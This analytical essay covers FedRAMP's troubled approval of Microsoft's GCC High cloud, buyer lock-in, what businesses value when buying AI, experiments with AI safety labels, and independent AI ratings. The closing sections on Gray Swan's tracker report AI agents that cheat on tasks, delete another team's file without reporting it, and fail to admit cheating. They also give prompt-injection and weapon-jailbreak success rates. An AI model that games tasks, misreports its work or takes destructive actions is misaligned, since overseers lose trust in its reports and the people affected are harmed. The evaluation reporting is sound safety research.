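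Pete Waterman became FedRAMP's director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team, which set aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team got through only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found "fundamental" problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. In its summary, the team described "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". One member called the package, the set of documents Microsoft had submitted, "a pile of shit". The remark was about Microsoft's evidence and doesn't show that the cloud was insecure, though ProPublica's headline applied it to the cloud itself.

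FedRAMP authorised GCC High on December 26, 2024. The reviewers explained that refusing would affect several agencies that already used it, and they judged an approval with conditions for continued oversight a "better value". In a cover report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, noted that the product carried unknown risks, and told agencies to review the package carefully and put their questions to Microsoft.

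### How lock-in weakened the review

Lock-in is the cost of leaving a supplier once its product is in use. Suppose that an agency values proof of a service's security at 10 and that moving its email and files to another supplier would cost 30. Before buying, it will pay up to 10 more for a service with proof than for an otherwise identical one without it. Once it is using the unproven service, it will stay, because leaving would cost 30 and gain it only 10. Reviewers would have to find something it cared about three times as much as that proof to make it leave.

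FedRAMP's reviewers were in this position from the start, because the Justice Department had already deployed GCC High when the product reached them. Microsoft had good reason to answer questions while it was trying to win the Justice Department's business, and less reason once the department depended on the product. Microsoft still wanted the approval, which would remove its customers' doubts, but it could evidently sell the product without it.

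By late 2024, approving GCC High with conditions may have been the best choice left. Agencies would probably have kept using it whatever FedRAMP decided, and the agreement at least gave FedRAMP some continuing oversight. The mistake was letting the product spread for more than four years before then.

Lock-in can also make a supplier's failures harder to escape. In FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026), a former White House policy official argued that a recent Microsoft outage showed how vulnerable the government is when it depends on one vendor. One remedy is to buy from several suppliers, and GAO included multi-vendor arrangements in its recommendations on cloud procurement.

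### Microsoft's reply and GSA's

Microsoft says there was no standard for the diagrams. Bergin called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and told ProPublica that something was always missing because nobody had defined a complete drawing. A spokesperson said Microsoft had found other ways to share the information, had supplied "comprehensive documentation" throughout, and had never received the feedback in the 2024 summary.

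The lack of a standard may explain some of the early confusion, but it doesn't explain why the diagrams were still inadequate after FedRAMP supplied a template, or why the 2024 team, which wasn't asking for diagrams, also lacked confidence in the product.

Paul Lorimer, a Microsoft vice-president, gave the company's public response in *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026) on the day of ProPublica's report. He called the reporting "flawed" and said that GCC High had passed an exhaustive review by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP, and that an action plan covered the remaining items, as is standard practice. ProPublica agrees that conditions are common, but says it was unusual to approve a product that reviewers had so little confidence in. Lorimer didn't mention the diagrams or the warning.

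GSA didn't answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It said in general that paying assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that an assessor with concerns should put them in its formal findings. It also said FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. A July 2024 White House memo had described a more demanding role for FedRAMP, as an expert body that would validate suppliers' security claims.

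GCC High seems to fall short even of GSA's version. The reviewers had written that the gaps in Microsoft's documentation would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". Agencies are supposed to make the final decision about risk, but they don't always use the information they get. GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous security monitoring for only three. For two of the eight, the agency couldn't show that it had reviewed the supplier's security reports. Four agencies are too few to represent the whole government.

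ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers based in China to service government systems, and in 2025 the Justice Department discovered that these included GCC High, despite the department's rule on US citizens. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for the department hadn't mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice. ProPublica didn't link any theft of data to GCC High itself.

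### Did Amazon and Google gain anything?

Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided the kind of detail that Microsoft didn't. If competition rewarded openness about security, Amazon and Google should have won business from Microsoft. ProPublica reports no such gain, and customers had little chance to reward openness because FedRAMP kept its doubts confidential. An agency choosing between Microsoft and Google in 2022 could see that GCC High was under review, but not that reviewers were still waiting for basic information. Since December 2024, all three companies have had FedRAMP authorisations, and only agencies that open GCC High's package will find the warning.

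The diagrams were potentially a good signal in Spence's sense, because Amazon and Google could probably describe their systems with less effort than Microsoft could. Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist who has worked with all three companies, says Amazon and Google built their systems from the ground up. Microsoft's old code made it harder to trace the data and to separate secure parts from insecure ones. Microsoft blames the complexity on the breadth of its products and its need to keep millions of customers running while it modernises. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the system easier to check. FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, so the diagrams no longer distinguished the suppliers.

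Sager called the result "security theater". That description fits the approval better than the review, since FedRAMP's staff found the problem and refused for years to ignore it. Schneier's *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security* (2026) repeats ProPublica's findings without adding any analysis.

Microsoft says it has made redesigning its systems for security a top priority since 2023, the year of the Chinese break-in. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that losing customers to Amazon or Google prompted the change. Microsoft's government cloud is still growing. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October*, reported that the company was adding another product to it.

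### What officials have done since

The government responded quickly to the news about engineers in China. *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern". The Pentagon then banned suppliers from using staff based in China, and in December 2025 President Trump signed a law that included a similar ban for Pentagon IT work. The authorisation of GCC High has had no comparable response. ProPublica's *Zero Trust Archives* lists the official actions that followed its reporting on Microsoft, and as of July 2026 none of them concerned the authorisation.

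The Justice Department can prosecute suppliers who lie to the government about security. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform, and she has pleaded not guilty. There is no public sign of a case over GCC High, and bringing one would require the department to investigate a product that it chose and defended. Rogers and Lisa Monaco, who had launched the department's campaign against cybersecurity fraud, both joined Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft says that both hirings followed the ethics rules and that hiring Rogers had no connection with the approval.

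### A faster FedRAMP

The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, cut FedRAMP's staff to about two dozen and its budget to $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Yet FedRAMP completed a record 144 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year and cleared its backlog. Spending 480 hours on each product, as GCC High required, would have taken about 69,000 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work for a staff of 24. Most products are simpler than GCC High, and a faster process helps smaller companies that couldn't wait two years. But people who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp.

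FedRAMP responded with a redesign called 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025. Suppliers used to describe their security in long written accounts. Under 20x they must produce measurements of it automatically and continuously, so software can do much of the checking. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that the new route was open to all suppliers that were ready. FedRAMP now calls its approvals certifications and grades them from Class A, the entry level, to Class D, which replaces the old top level.

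Continuous measurement could catch slow repairs, one of the problems reviewers found in GCC High. In July 2026, Waterman said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly shouldn't sell to agencies (SC Media, 2026, *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies*). GSA put him on leave at the end of that month over his comments that veterans' preference in federal hiring was keeping experienced technical staff out of his office. He returned in late August (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave*). As of November, no product had a 20x certificate in Class D, the level that matters for a system like GCC High.

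FedRAMP now enforces some rules. In July 2026 it tested whether suppliers would answer an emergency email. Suppliers of 652 services replied, and FedRAMP began revoking certification for the ten services whose suppliers didn't. The requirement is modest, but it applies equally to all suppliers, and they can't argue that no standard exists.

FedRAMP (2026) also proposed a temporary route to certification without a sponsoring agency. The route was meant for suppliers that had lost their sponsors, but it could also reduce lock-in, because FedRAMP can more easily refuse a product that no agency uses yet. Another proposal would let a SOC 2 Type II report count towards entry-level status, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*. Entry-level status would then have the same weaknesses as SOC 2 unless FedRAMP checked the evidence behind the report.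 The Marketplace now marks products under a corrective action plan, which should help buyers. But FedRAMP has stopped publishing figures on how many agencies reuse each authorisation, so it is harder for the public to see how dependent the government is on a product.

### The same process for AI

FedRAMP began giving priority to some AI services in August 2025 and added ChatGPT to its list in September. In the autumn of 2026, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to earn a full 20x certificate in Class C, roughly the old middle level. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that ChatGPT had a Class C certificate from the pilot phase, Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B, and Anthropic had products in the queue. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely, but it lacks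 data on how widely.

Like SOC 2 reports, these certificates mainly concern data protection, so an agency learns little from them about how a chatbot will behave. Discounts may lock agencies into an AI service before they find out, because they lower the cost of starting to use it but not the cost of leaving. The Trump administration has arranged discounted AI tools for agencies. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compared these discounts to Microsoft's offer of $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade after the cyberattacks of the early 2020s. An earlier ProPublica investigation had called the $150 million pledge a "calculated business maneuver".

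## What AI buyers say they want and what they buy

Unlike the Justice Department, which couldn't easily leave Microsoft, a company that buys access to an AI model can often switch suppliers. Its programs send requests to the model over the internet, and redirecting them to a competitor's model can take little work. Many companies pay several AI developers at once. If these customers cared about safety, they could reward it quickly. Surveys record what they say they care about, and their payments give some idea of which of those concerns they act on.

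### What buyers say

The most encouraging figure for believers in a race to the top comes from a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. In it, 46% of organisations gave security and safety as a reason for moving to a new language model. Price followed at 44%, performance at 42% and new capabilities at 41%. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the figures.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The four percentages add up to 173%, so respondents could give several reasons, and the figures don't show which one was decisive. Their order could easily be due to chance, since a survey of 600 people, the size of Menlo's that year, has a margin of error of around four points either way. Menlo also combined security and safety in one answer. A bank worried about its customers' records would have ticked the same box as a buyer worried that a model might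 help terrorists, and there are many more buyers of the first kind.

Data protection does better when buyers can name several priorities than when they have to choose one. The analyst firm Futurum found that 51% of organisations counted data handling and privacy controls among their main criteria for choosing an AI supplier, just behind technical expertise and ahead of price at 45%. In Gartner's *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority*, an online poll of 70 people that did not offer cost as an option, 36% picked performance, 29% integration with other software, and only 23% data privacy and security.

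Mallun Yen, who invests in companies that sell AI to businesses, surveyed 123 senior managers about what they wanted from AI (*Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*, 2026). They asked for tools that connect to their existing systems, act without prompting and know a particular field. They worried about leaks of their data and had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, law and compliance. A third said their biggest obstacle was finding time to research and test new tools, and about 70% didn't measure what AI did for them. Companies in that 70% are unlikely to check whether the AI they buy endangers anyone else.

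### Surveys that suit their sponsors

Surveys that ask buyers whether and why they have changed supplier get closer to revealed preference, but their results conflict. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large companies and found that, over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% hadn't changed models, and 11% had changed supplier. Menlo concluded that companies switch for performance, not price. A Harris Poll survey of 600 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku found that 55% had changed supplier at least once, mainly to reduce costs.

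The results differ partly because one survey covered a single year and the other covered any time in the past. Each result also suits its sponsor. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, whose best models are expensive, and Dataiku sells software that lets companies swap models and control their spending. Neither sponsor reported safety as the main reason for switching.

Menlo's two surveys together allow a rough estimate of how many companies switch suppliers partly for security or safety. If 11% of companies change supplier in a year, and 46% of those have security or safety among their reasons, the share is about 5% of companies a year. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the 46% came from a different year and included companies that only upgraded. Most of the 5% would also have had other reasons.

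Investors disagree about which AI company leads in sales to businesses. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models and OpenAI 27%, based on Menlo's survey of 495 American decision-makers. A month later, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and gave OpenAI about 56%. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) acknowledge in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that a16z has invested in OpenAI and that the survey's sample wasn't random. The a16z survey also left out coding start-ups, and Anthropic is strongest in coding, so each estimate may fairly describe a different market.

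The two firms do agree on why Anthropic grew. Menlo credits Anthropic's lead in coding, where it estimated the company's share at 54%. In the a16z survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers were using one of its two most advanced models, and executives who chose Anthropic for software development and data analysis consistently cited rapid gains in capability. a16z has invested in OpenAI and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic's models, which makes this explanation more believable than either firm's claims about market share.

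In the a16z survey, trust mostly benefited familiar suppliers. When an existing supplier offered a suitable AI product, 65% of companies preferred it, citing trust, integration with their systems and simpler procurement. Microsoft benefited most, leading in both office chatbots and coding assistants. This trust probably comes more from years of dealing with a company than from knowing how secure it is, and the experience of FedRAMP's reviewers supports this.

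### What company payments show

Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, counts how many of its business customers pay each AI developer. This is better evidence than a survey, although Ramp's customers may not be typical and payments don't show why a business chose a developer. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that 24.4% of these customers paid Anthropic in February 2026, up from one in 25 a year earlier. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share reached 34.4% in April, passing OpenAI's share, which was 32.3%, for the first time.

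Customers can evidently switch suppliers. Ramp (2026) reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, and that 52% of the businesses using Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Wang and colleagues think switching is getting harder, and although three-quarters of Menlo's respondents changed models, most of those stayed with the same supplier. Still, a business that already pays two developers can shift toward the safer one just by sending it more of its work.

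Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, doubted that Anthropic's lead would last. The newsletter *Data Points* summarised the reasons in *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*. Anthropic earns more when customers use more computing, even if a cheaper model would do, and Uber had already spent its 2026 AI budget on Claude. Anthropic's service had got worse because it was short of computing power, and it had made processing images more expensive. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* adds that OpenAI's coding tool does the same tasks for less and that it costs very little to switch. If customers had chosen Anthropic mainly for its safety, a cheaper rival would be less of a threat.

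Cost became a bigger worry during 2026. Constellation Research's *Here's what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far* (2026) describes executives who were shocked by their AI bills in the first half of the year and wanted above all to keep their options open. In a survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting other programs, 81% of leaders were at least a little concerned about depending on particular AI suppliers. Nearly half cited the difficulty of moving data as a concern, and 41% cited sudden price rises. These worries make it easier for both careful suppliers and merely cheap ones to win business.

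### Why customers choose Anthropic

Some customers mention safety. Gunjan Patel, a director of engineering at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told the technology news site VentureBeat that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more" than other developers and discussed security in every meeting. Palo Alto Networks gave Claude to 2,500 developers. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, found in its own evaluation that Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". In its buyers' guide, Dataiku calls Claude a strong default for healthcare, finance and government because of its safety-first design and its rules on customer data.

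VentureBeat argues more broadly from such examples that customers want AI that behaves predictably, and that Anthropic's work to prevent deception and other dangerous behaviour also makes its models more consistent from one version to the next. Customers would then be paying for safety without having asked for it. This would help a race to the top, because other people would benefit from what customers want for themselves.

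The argument is plausible for some kinds of safety. A coding assistant that lies about whether it ran the tests is a nuisance to its user, and the same behavior could be dangerous in a more powerful system. But a reliable model can still help a criminal, and preventing that means refusing some requests, which may annoy customers with legitimate reasons for asking. Buyers who want a predictable assistant therefore have reason to reward work on reliability but little reason to reward work on preventing misuse.

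VentureBeat's evidence is also thin. The article measures the thoroughness of safety testing partly by the length of the documents published with each model, 153 pages for one of Anthropic's and 60 for one of OpenAI's. Its market figures come from Menlo, which attributed them to coding ability. One of its main sources, Simon Smith of the marketing agency Klick Health, preferred Claude for business writing because its style had suffered less as the model became more intelligent. Palo Alto Networks sells security, so it is an unusually demanding customer. The article reports that its developers built features 20% to 30% faster with Claude, which would have been a good reason to choose it regardless of security.

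### What buyers ask their suppliers

Procurement staff, whose job includes asking vendors hard questions, often get involved in a purchase late or not at all. Tully and colleagues estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications begins with individual employees who start using a tool, compared with 7% for ordinary software. Counting employees who pay with their own cards, the share might be close to 40%. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying* found that procurement staff help make the decision in only 53% of business purchases.

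When governments do ask suppliers about their AI products, they learn little. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, wrote a standard questionnaire for suppliers called the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions and is used by more than 300 public bodies. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 suppliers and officials. Suppliers explained the purpose of their products well, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. But 22 got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images".

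Suppliers answered the question about performance no better. Twenty-one gave no results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One supplier that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Nobody reported a result on a public dataset, so an official couldn't have compared two products even if both suppliers had answered fully. Some suppliers wrote instead about how much time their product saved.

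Suppliers were vague partly because completed forms can become public, and several feared that competitors would copy their methods. Many had also built their products on a model from a larger developer such as OpenAI and didn't know how that developer had trained it. Officials weren't always curious about how the AI worked. One in the study said they cared only about how it solved the problem.

Most of the suppliers interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often because they thought it would help them stand out, and one said that sharing more had brought better opportunities. The theory of unravelling predicts that good sellers will want this. But the forms gave suppliers no common test to do well on, and the coalition mainly checked whether the forms were complete. Agencies therefore fell back on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, which don't cover the model's behaviour. Kuehnert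 and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to start a conversation and relying on independent audits and trials for the evaluation itself.

Contracts focus on protecting the buyer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an AI supplier promise in writing not to train its models on the customer's data, and that the customer have the right to audit this. The contract should also say who owns the output, require logs, and make the supplier report a breach soon enough for the customer to meet its own legal deadline, which is 72 hours under European data protection law. The supplier should guarantee where its training data came from and agree to cover the customer's losses if someone sues over the output. The customer should keep a file on the supplier's certificates and EU AI Act status, and update it whenever the model changes.

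Forrester reports that more than 60% of business buyers pay for some kind of trial. A trial on the buyer's own work tests reliability well, but it won't show whether the model would help someone attack a power station, because nobody taking part has any reason to test that.

"Safety" in these surveys and documents can therefore mean at least four things, and buyers check them very unevenly.

| Risk | Who suffers first | How buyers check | Does it affect what they buy? |
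|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks or misuse of data | The buyer and its customers | SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates, a ban on training with the buyer's data | Probably as a minimum requirement |
| Unreliable output | The buyer | Trials, and occasionally the supplier's accuracy figures | Yes, alongside capability and price |
| Legal claims | The buyer | Guarantees about training data, a promise to cover losses | Lawyers have reason to insist, but the surveys don't measure it |
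| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Mostly people who bought nothing | No check in any of the surveys or documents above | No sign that it does |

The last row shows the externality problem from the numerical example at the start. A city that buys a chatbot to answer questions about building permits can reasonably say that bioweapons are not its responsibility. The chatbot's supplier can say the same, since it only rents the model. Their money still goes to the developer whose safeguards matter, but neither asks about those safeguards.

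Data protection is the best candidate for a race to the top, and part of that race may already have happened. a16z (2025) found that large companies used open-weight models partly because running a model on their own computers kept their data safe. A year later, companies in Wang and colleagues' survey gave data security as a reason for preferring closed models, and about 80% were comfortable buying directly from the developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. (Concern about data may also help explain why Chinese open-weight models had only 1% of large companies' use in Menlo's December survey.) According to Dataiku, Anthropic and OpenAI now both exclude business customers' requests from training by default. This benefits customers, though the surveys can't show that competition caused it, and it no longer gives buyers a reason to prefer either company.

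### Experiments with AI labels

Buyers might care more about safety if it were easier to see, as crash ratings made it for cars. Researchers have tested this by showing people AI products with and without a safety label. The participants were members of the public, not procurement staff, and the products were usually fictional, so the results only measure stated preferences.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, a Swiss study by Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), combined 12 interviews with a census-representative survey of 302 people. A label certifying that an AI system was trustworthy raised people's trust in it and their willingness to use it, especially for high-stakes uses such as screening job applications, compared with low-stakes ones such as recommending music. In the interviews, a label could ease worries about privacy, but doubts about whether the AI worked well were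 harder to settle.

*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports conjoint experiments with 203 people in Germany. Participants judged options that differed in several features at once, and the researchers worked out from their answers how much each feature counted. The choice of certifying organisation had the largest influence on trust. How often it checked, and against which criteria, mattered moderately, while codes of conduct and self-certification had a negligible effect. For risky uses, people trusted a certificate for the AI application itself more than one for the developer's processes or management. The existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers management.

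A label may also need a certifier behind it. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found no significant difference between the two adjectives in whether people thought car AI abuses the information and advantage it has over its users. Even a careless company can call its product trustworthy without certification, so participants were right to ignore the label.

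*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Participants were asked to imagine applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to assess applicants. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of what it meant. Participants then rated their trust in the system and their intention to use such systems on a scale from 1 to 7.

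| Study | Participants | Label | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, recruited through social media and direct messages | Simple | 1.10 points |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | 2.21 points |
| 2 | The same 232 | Lists seven requirements for trustworthy AI | 2.46 points |
| 3 | 846, chosen to represent the UK population | Lists seven requirements for trustworthy AI | 0.55 points |

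The label's effect in the British sample was less than a quarter of its effect in the second study. The participants recruited through social media were mostly in their twenties and lived mainly in Germany, so the British figure is probably a better guide to how the wider public would react. Unlike the Swiss study, the British study found no significant difference in the label's effect on trust between high-stakes and low-stakes uses.

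De Almeida and colleagues found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. In Pfeuffer's *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), 102 people in Germany rated a smart fridge and a voice assistant, first without information and then with labels showing low, medium or high data security. Trust rose with each level, and so did the extra price they said they would accept. But before they saw any labels, they trusted the products about as much as they later trusted those labelled medium.

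When buyers give unlabelled products the benefit of the doubt, a supplier with poor security does better with no label than with a low grade, which stops unravelling. De Almeida and colleagues explicitly told participants that the unlabelled system had not received a certificate, but shops don't usually put a notice on products that lack a voluntary label. The findings suggest that labels would put more pressure on careless suppliers if every supplier had to display its grade, even a bad one.

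None of these experiments tested a label on a product that was actually safer. The label raised trust in MyJob even though MyJob didn't exist, so this effect would be as useful to a dishonest certifier as to an honest one.

### Why few companies pay for independent checks

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), studied the market for AI assurance, its term for services that measure and report whether AI systems are trustworthy. The report drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 30 interviews and focus groups with 35 members of the public. It estimated that 524 firms in Britain sold assurance and added about £1 billion a year to the economy, and concluded that demand was below its potential, for reasons that fit the surveys of AI buyers.

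Companies and the public had a limited understanding of the risks. Most companies that bought assurance did so to protect their reputations, a motive that doesn't cover harms nobody would trace back to them. Consumers worried about only a few kinds of risk, so their purchases gave businesses no clear signal about which risks to reduce. Nearly all business leaders knew about risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 35% had heard of red teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave. Developers of the most powerful models rely heavily on red teaming to look for dangerous capabilities. Only 44% of the leaders were comfortable showing that their AI complied with existing rules.

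Demand for assurance was strongest in industries such as finance and pharmaceuticals, where companies are used to having their work checked. Buyers were also increasingly considering foreign laws, such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, when they chose services. More companies seem to buy assurance because of law and habit than because of competition.

Britain also had no system for checking whether assurance services worked and no fully active scheme for certifying AI. The largest group of assurance suppliers, 225 of the 524, were AI developers. People in the focus groups didn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with profits to make, and one asked for "a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff".

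In November 2024 the department promised an online platform to guide companies, a shared vocabulary, and a plan for independent assurance by the end of the year. The UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. In it, the government announced a consortium to write a code of ethics and a list of skills for assurance professionals, and to identify the information they need from the companies they check. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods, due to open in spring 2026. The government considered certifying assurance processes and accrediting assurance firms, but judged the market too immature for either to work fully. The plan did not cover certifying AI products, although that is closest to what Kahdan and colleagues' participants trusted most for risky uses.

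Nearly all of this should make the people who do the checking better at it, but it gives companies no new reason to hire them. The main exception was an earlier idea for a free questionnaire, AI Management Essentials, which the department hoped to build into government purchasing. Suppliers would then have had a large customer asking about AI, though they would have filled in the questionnaire themselves.

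## Ratings and certificates for AI

Most of the labels in those experiments were fictional, but by late 2026 AI buyers could consult real ones. Four come closest to a crash rating. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, publishes scores in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), to insurance.

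| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | Who pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | How models behave on set tasks | Gray Swan's own researchers | Gray Swan | Public percentages for each model |
| AI Safety Index | Companies' policies, practices and disclosures | A panel of reviewers | The institute | Public letter grades for each company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | A certification body | The company seeking the certificate | Pass or fail |
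| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the safeguards around it | An approved auditor and technical testers | The company selling the agent | Pass or fail, and easier access to insurance |

Only the tracker and the index let a buyer compare suppliers, and only the tracker compares products.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. According to the tracker, Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run each new model on them and publish every result. The 17 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, cover topics such as help with chemical weapons and resistance to hackers. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in the models' training data.

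One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The benchmark has 25 scenarios like this in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each version five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

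| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, out of 20. If a company gave each model 1,000 tasks like these, it could expect about 8 cheats from Astra and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how often they would cheat on the job. But a gap this wide is useful to anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised. Brand names are a poor guide, because Google makes both the third model in the table and the last.

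The order near the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%, so chance could explain much of its lead over Gemini 4 Neon. If every scenario had exactly five runs, one cheat would add 0.8 points to the average, and Astra's whole score would come from a single bad run in 125. (A score of 4.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8, so some scenarios must have had a different number of runs.)

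An average also doesn't show where a model cheats. A model could score 8% by cheating occasionally in every scenario, or by cheating every time in two of the 25 and never in the others. The second model would be a poor choice for a company whose work resembled those two scenarios. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a buyer can check, though car buyers mostly ignored the detailed grades behind the badge. The score doesn't reflect severity either, if a harmless shortcut counts as much as a deleted file.

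### What the cheating score leaves out

A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to attack. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives results for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with about a 2% chance of failing at least once in 15 different attacks, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

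Gray Swan also measures how easily a stranger can get a model to help with a weapon, which none of the surveys of AI buyers asked about. A single attempt to get past the safeguards on biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would have even odds of succeeding at least once after about 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn and developers can close their accounts, but Gray Swan did find that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Most of the people at risk aren't customers, so buyers have little reason of their own to look at these figures.

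Other testers don't always agree with Gray Swan. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates of 7.8% and 9.1% for the two Claude models and 11.4% to 14.1% for the three GPT models. Gray Swan ranked OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, although it tested newer models on different tasks.

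The differences can be much larger. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), by a researcher at the security firm Dreadnode, compares three estimates of cheating on hacking benchmarks. The US standards agency had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis checked runs individually and found it in 37.1% of successful runs when models had no instructions against cheating. Unlike crash testers, who have agreed how to measure the force on a dummy's chest, AI testers haven't agreed on what to count as cheating or which runs to count it in.

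Kouremetis also told 22 models not to cheat. With the strictest wording, which threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though in four models the instructions sometimes made cheating more common. A buyer's instructions may therefore matter about as much as its choice of model.

### Gray Swan's customers

Gray Swan sells to the companies it grades. Faisal reports that it offers private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. The company told TechCrunch that it keeps editorial control of the results. It is developing 12 more safety tests with Nvidia. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models came first in the cheating test.

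Nothing suggests that these ties affected the scores. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection despite the partnership, and Google's did best. But the tasks are private. This helps prevent developers from training for the test, but it also means that outsiders can't repeat the tests and buyers have to trust Gray Swan's results. Euro NCAP instead publishes its rules in advance, so carmakers can design for the test and everyone can see what a star means.

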